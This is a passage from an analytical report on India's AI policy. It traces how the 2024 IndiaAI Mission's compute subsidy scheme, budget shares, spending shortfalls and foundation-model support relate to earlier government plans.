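He claimed only that India had the potential to lead. These objections do not refute that, but they suggest that the data would first need years of digitising, labelling and sharing. Kant was more careful in September, when he said the summit aimed to help create a data-rich environment, whereas Sawhney had described India as one already.

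### Risk, jobs and regulation

Sawhney is not known to have publicly discussed the risks of AI, its effect on jobs, bias, privacy or how the government should regulate it. The closest he came was saying at the Microsoft summit in November 2020 that businesses should be able to build on public platforms "in a fair and trustworthy manner". In context, he was talking about how companies and the government share a platform, and "fair" may refer to equal access for businesses rather than to bias in AI systems. In September 2020 he also listed "Future of Work" and "Responsible AI" among the topics of the RAISE 2020 summit, but did not give his views on either.

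Others in the government did speak about these subjects. Prasad said at the portal's launch that AI should support people "rather than making human beings less relevant". Modi told the summit that trust in AI requires transparent algorithms and accountability, and urged the world to guard against the weaponisation of AI by non-state actors, according to PMIndia's *India to become global hub for Artificial Intelligence*. After the government deferred the Cabinet plan, MeitY consulted other ministries again amid concern about job losses and promised "judicious" use of AI. OpenGov Asia attributes that position to the ministry, not to Sawhney.

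The 2025 conference profile, published after his retirement, covers digital payments, cyber security and public platforms but includes no opinions on AI. The INDIAai portal's own profile, *Shri. Ajay Prakash Sawhney*, describes his part in developing a technical institute in Hyderabad and attracting technology companies to the city but does not mention AI policy. This does not show that he was unconcerned about the risks, because most of his known remarks come from promotional events, where speakers rarely dwell on problems, and a Secretary gives much of his advice to ministers in private.

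## The IndiaAI Mission and what it took from the earlier plans

Sawhney spoke in May 2021 of an AI mission "now taking shape", but the government did not fund a large AI programme until March 2024. MeitY worked on several versions in between.

In February 2022, the month Sawhney left, NeGD's head, Abhishek Singh, was still planning "centres for transformational AI", according to Tech Observer's *Centre to bet big on transformational artificial intelligence*. Each would serve one sector, and MeitY would set them up with companies and universities. NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy had used almost the same name for its application centres. Singh also announced a "fund of funds" for startups, a state fund that invests in venture capital funds.

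In March 2023 the junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, promised an "India AI programme" by early April, Shinde reported in *India's own AI matrix by early April*. He described it as a very large public collection of datasets, together with three centres of excellence from that year's budget. He did not mention compute in his reported remarks. By October, compute was one of the programme's two "key areas", alongside datasets, according to The Hans India's *IT Minister will support data development for AI models*. Press reports that spring had described Indian researchers who could not build large language models for lack of computing power, which may explain the change.

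### The working groups of 2023

MeitY had by then set up seven working groups, which submitted a joint report on 13 October 2023 (Singal, 2023, *First Edition of IndiaAI report submitted to Centre*). The groups covered centres of excellence, datasets, government data management, startups, skills, compute and AI chips.

The introduction to IndiaAI's expert group report omits the four committees of 2018 but mentions a "National Program on AI", which MeitY was already implementing and which the new scheme would "complement". MeitY therefore presented IndiaAI as separate from the old programme, which had four components: a data management office, a national centre for AI, skills and responsible AI. It is unclear how much of the old programme existed by then. It had no known Cabinet approval, so it may have been a set of small projects within the ministry's ordinary budget.

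The compute group wanted one centre with 10,000 GPUs for training models, four medium-sized centres and twelve small ones. Together, the centres would have 24,500 GPUs and a capacity of 80 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops). In the report's summary, the proposed capacity is only 6 exaflops, and the groups did not explain the difference. They suggested sharing the cost with private companies and subsidising prices for startups and researchers.

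The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024. According to the official announcement on PMINDIA, the mission would provide "10,000 or more" GPUs through public-private partnership. A new division of MeitY's Digital India Corporation, called IndiaAI, would run the mission.

### Seven parts and their budgets

The Mission has seven parts. MeitY's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025), a reply to Parliament, gives the five-year budget for each.

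| Part | Purpose | Rs crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | GPUs for startups and researchers | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Money for AI startups at all stages | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | AI degrees, fellowships and teaching labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | AI for problems that ministries and states put forward | 689.05 | 6.6% |
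| Datasets Platform | Access to non-personal data | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Tools and guidelines for responsible AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Total | | 10,371.92 | |

Compute gets almost 23 times as much money as the datasets platform, and safety gets a fifth as much as overheads. The Mission's budget averages about Rs 2,074 crore a year, compared with roughly Rs 1,400 crore for NITI Aayog's 2019 plan.

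### How the compute scheme works

The government invites cloud companies to offer most of the GPUs rather than buying them itself. Each company bids an hourly price, and IndiaAI approves the successful bidders as suppliers. Startups, researchers and universities then apply for GPU time, and the government pays part of the hourly price for those it accepts.

The average lowest bid after three rounds was nearly Rs 115 per GPU hour, and about Rs 140 for Nvidia's H100, a high-end chip, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). Users pay about Rs 65, according to Sahdev's *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026). If the team working on rice diseases needed 2,000 GPU hours at these average prices, the supplier would receive Rs 230,000, of which the team would pay Rs 130,000 and the state Rs 100,000.

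The first call, in August 2024, had a target of 10,000 GPUs, and companies offered 18,693. By June 2026 the total had passed 38,000, according to ANI's *Saurabh Vijay Takes Charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission, Driving AI Ecosystem* (2026).

Demand has been weaker. A senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government therefore plans to let suppliers sell spare capacity abroad at commercial prices. In the latest round of 10,000 more GPUs, it will also buy five years' worth of GPU time and pass it on to users as they apply.

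This moves the risk of idle machines from the companies to the state. Ten thousand GPUs running constantly for five years would supply 438 million hours. At the average bid, those hours would cost about Rs 5,037 crore, more than the Mission's entire compute budget. If users took every hour and paid Rs 65 an hour, the state's share would fall to about Rs 2,190 crore. The government may negotiate lower prices or buy fewer hours, but it has a strong reason to find users.

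### Results and spending

The fullest recent figures come from a government reply to Parliament in August 2026, reported in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The government had approved 237 projects for subsidised compute, totalling 9.3 million GPU hours. It had chosen 20 proposals for foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Competitions had produced 62 prototypes, and public bodies were using 20 AI systems.

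The 38,000 GPUs could supply 9.3 million GPU-hours in about ten days, but the 9.3 million figure probably leaves out most of the computing for foundation models. At the average bid, that many hours cost about Rs 107 crore. But Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* puts the compute subsidy at over Rs 1,100 crore, with more than 85% of it for Indian generative models.

That subsidy figure must include money the government had promised but not yet paid, although Takshashila, a policy think tank, describes it as "disbursed". The Mission spent only Rs 19.24 crore in 2024–25. For 2025–26 the government budgeted Rs 2,000 crore and later cut the estimate to Rs 800 crore. Total spending by March 2026 was therefore about Rs 819 crore, less than the subsidy alone.

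The budget for 2026–27 is Rs 1,000 crore. Even if the Mission spends the full amount, it will have used less than 18% of its total funding in the first three of its five years. To spend the rest on time, it would have to spend almost Rs 4,300 crore in each of the last two years, more than four times the 2026–27 budget.

The Mission also changed leaders in June 2026. Saurabh Vijay became its chief executive while remaining head of the authority that runs Aadhaar. Sudeep Shrivastava, a joint secretary at MeitY, became chief operating officer.

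### What came from the earlier plans

The official history mostly credits NITI Aayog. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026) dates AI's emergence as a national priority to NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy, then moves on to the Mission. It places the strategy first but does not show which parts of the Mission came from it.

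**Compute.** The 2023 compute group listed NITI Aayog's earlier AIRAWAT paper among its references. The group's chairman, Hemant Darbari, was a former head of C-DAC, which built a first version of AIRAWAT with MeitY. This version had 320 GPUs and a capacity of 200 AI petaflops, twice the minimum NITI Aayog had set. Combined with an older machine, it ranked 75th among the world's supercomputers in 2023. It was built outside the Mission and was probably too small for the demand that large language models created.

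The Mission kept AIRAWAT's purpose but reversed its main design choice by relying on commercial clouds for GPUs, which NITI Aayog had decided against. The advantage is scale, since companies offered almost 60 times as many GPUs in the first round as AIRAWAT had. The government has since ordered its own machine, with about 1.1 exaflops, for a state data centre in Delhi, which is closer to NITI Aayog's plan.

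**Data.** The datasets platform now operates as AIKosh, which Odisha Diary's *IndiaAI Mission Organises Workshop on AIKosh to Strengthen India's AI-Ready Data Ecosystem* (2026) describes as the Mission's national platform for datasets and models. The 2023 design closely resembled NAIRP, the hub Committee A had proposed. It had a common metadata standard and one search across many owners' datasets, and users could share code and models as well as data. Ministries could keep their data on their own systems and list only a description.

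The datasets group did not mention NAIRP, however, and its chairman, Amitabh Nag, came from the language platform Bhashini. The only evidence of a link is the resemblance between the two designs, which is weak evidence because almost any national data catalogue needs a metadata standard and a search function. The group's design also let owners charge for data and restrict who could use it, so it was partly a version of NITI Aayog's proposed marketplace.

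The clearest link between the portal and the Mission is through people and organisations. Abhishek Singh headed NeGD when the National AI Portal opened, chaired the 2023 working group on managing government data, and later headed IndiaAI. NASSCOM had a member in the group on centres of excellence, and the compute group cited the portal as an existing government initiative. Ideas from the old plans could have reached the Mission through these connections, but the connections do not show that any particular idea did.

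**Centres of excellence.** Committee C, NITI Aayog and the 2019 interim budget had all proposed these. The 2023 working group cited none of these proposals and traced its three centres to the finance minister's 2023 budget speech. Committee C wanted companies to lead the centres that put AI to use, while the 2023 group gave every centre to a university, with companies as partners. The group expected each centre to cover half its costs within three years and all its costs within five. The idea probably survived because it was common in Indian science policy, and Singh's remarks in 2022 show that it was still current at MeitY. By August 2026 the government had also approved 58 AI centres of excellence across the states and territories, 22 of which had started.

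The Mission's skills programme slightly resembles Committee C's proposal, but nothing else links the two. Its budget is less than a fifth of what the committee wanted, and it pays for teaching students rather than mass retraining. The Mission supports more than 13,000 students and has opened 27 labs that teach basic courses in smaller cities, with 543 more to come.

The match on startups is much closer. Committee C asked for Rs 2,000 crore to invest in venture funds, and the Mission set aside Rs 1,942.5 crore for startups. Singh's fund of funds in 2022 may link the two, but no known document connects the sums. In February 2025, MeitY was still consulting on how to distribute the Mission's startup money.

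**Safety and governance.** The Safe and Trusted AI part began with eight projects on subjects such as bias, privacy, auditing and making a model forget data it has learned. The privacy work overlaps with Committee D's interest in anonymisation, but most of the projects concern fairness and transparency. Another part of the Mission, a competition to build AI tools that sort citizens' reports of cybercrime, is closer to the committee's security proposals. Neither the projects nor the competition cites Committee D, so these links are also based on resemblance.

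The government issued its non-binding AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025, as PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* notes. The guidelines resemble Committee C's advice, but too little is known of Committee D's views on ethics and liability to compare those with the guidelines. Pressure for firmer rules has grown since. In March 2026 the parliamentary committee recommended that the government consider a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI. In October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. It had not appeared by 6 December, and MeitY attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

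### Indian foundation models

The largest new element is public support for Indian foundation models. None of the plans of 2018 to 2020 included a programme to build general-purpose models, which were much less prominent then.

The Mission covers the model builders' actual compute costs and adds 25% of that sum for other expenses, such as datasets and staff. Builders keep the intellectual property. The state was also due to take a stake in at least one builder, receiving 1–2% of the startup Sarvam in return for subsidised compute, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At Sarvam's reported valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15–30 million.

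Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Other teams have released speech, video and multilingual models. More followed in November 2026, including Chariot-1 (IANS, *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission*, 2026).

Sawhney said in 2021 that the applied parts of the coming mission would get "primary focus", but application development receives 6.6% of the budget, about a third of the sum for foundation models. The contrast is smaller in practice, because the government wants many of these models to help people use public services in their own languages. Takshashila sees the Mission as an effort to spread useful AI among ordinary people, and notes that American and Chinese laboratories still lead in advanced reasoning.

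### Compute or data?

Sahdev, a physicist and newspaper columnist, argues that the Mission spends its money on the wrong input. He writes that the price of computing falls every year whatever India does, and that a GPU bought today will be scrap within about eight years. Good Indian-language data, he argues, are becoming scarcer because machine-written text is filling the internet, elderly speakers of small languages are dying, and privacy rules make new collections more expensive. He would keep the compute subsidy but spend any additional money on recording speakers and digitising court records, radio archives and university theses.

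The 2023 compute group made the government's case for compute, arguing that nobody can build or run complex AI models without enough of it and that India would fall behind other countries. In July 2026, Vaishnaw promised more capacity to support the country's growing AI industry, according to Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026). A startup that has to train a model this year gains little from prices that fall over a decade. Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported in October that Indian AI builders had funding but were struggling to get chips, memory and power.

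That finding is hard to reconcile with an official's complaint the same month that there was too little demand for GPUs. Both could be right if builders need newer chips or larger connected clusters than the scheme offers, or if applying takes too long. In either case, simply adding GPUs would not solve the problem.

The budget shares alone do not prove the Mission neglects data, because GPUs cost far more than a catalogue. Other parts of the budget also include some money for data. If the model builders' compute support comes to Rs 935 crore, which is 85% of Takshashila's figure, the 25% supplement adds about Rs 234 crore. That is more than the datasets platform's whole budget, although part of the supplement pays for staff. Bhashini also collects language data. In December 2026 its chief executive, Nag, described supplying datasets to developers as a focus of government work, according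 to webindia123's *Data is the oil for AI models* (2026).

The parliamentary committee's findings support Sahdev better. It identified shortages of compute, skills and data, and considered access to data the most serious. His case is strongest for recordings and archives. Companies have little reason to pay for a public collection in a small language, and nobody can make the recordings once the speakers have died. This work need not take money from compute. The government cut Rs 1,200 crore from the Mission's 2025–26 budget, six times what the datasets platform is due to receive over five years.
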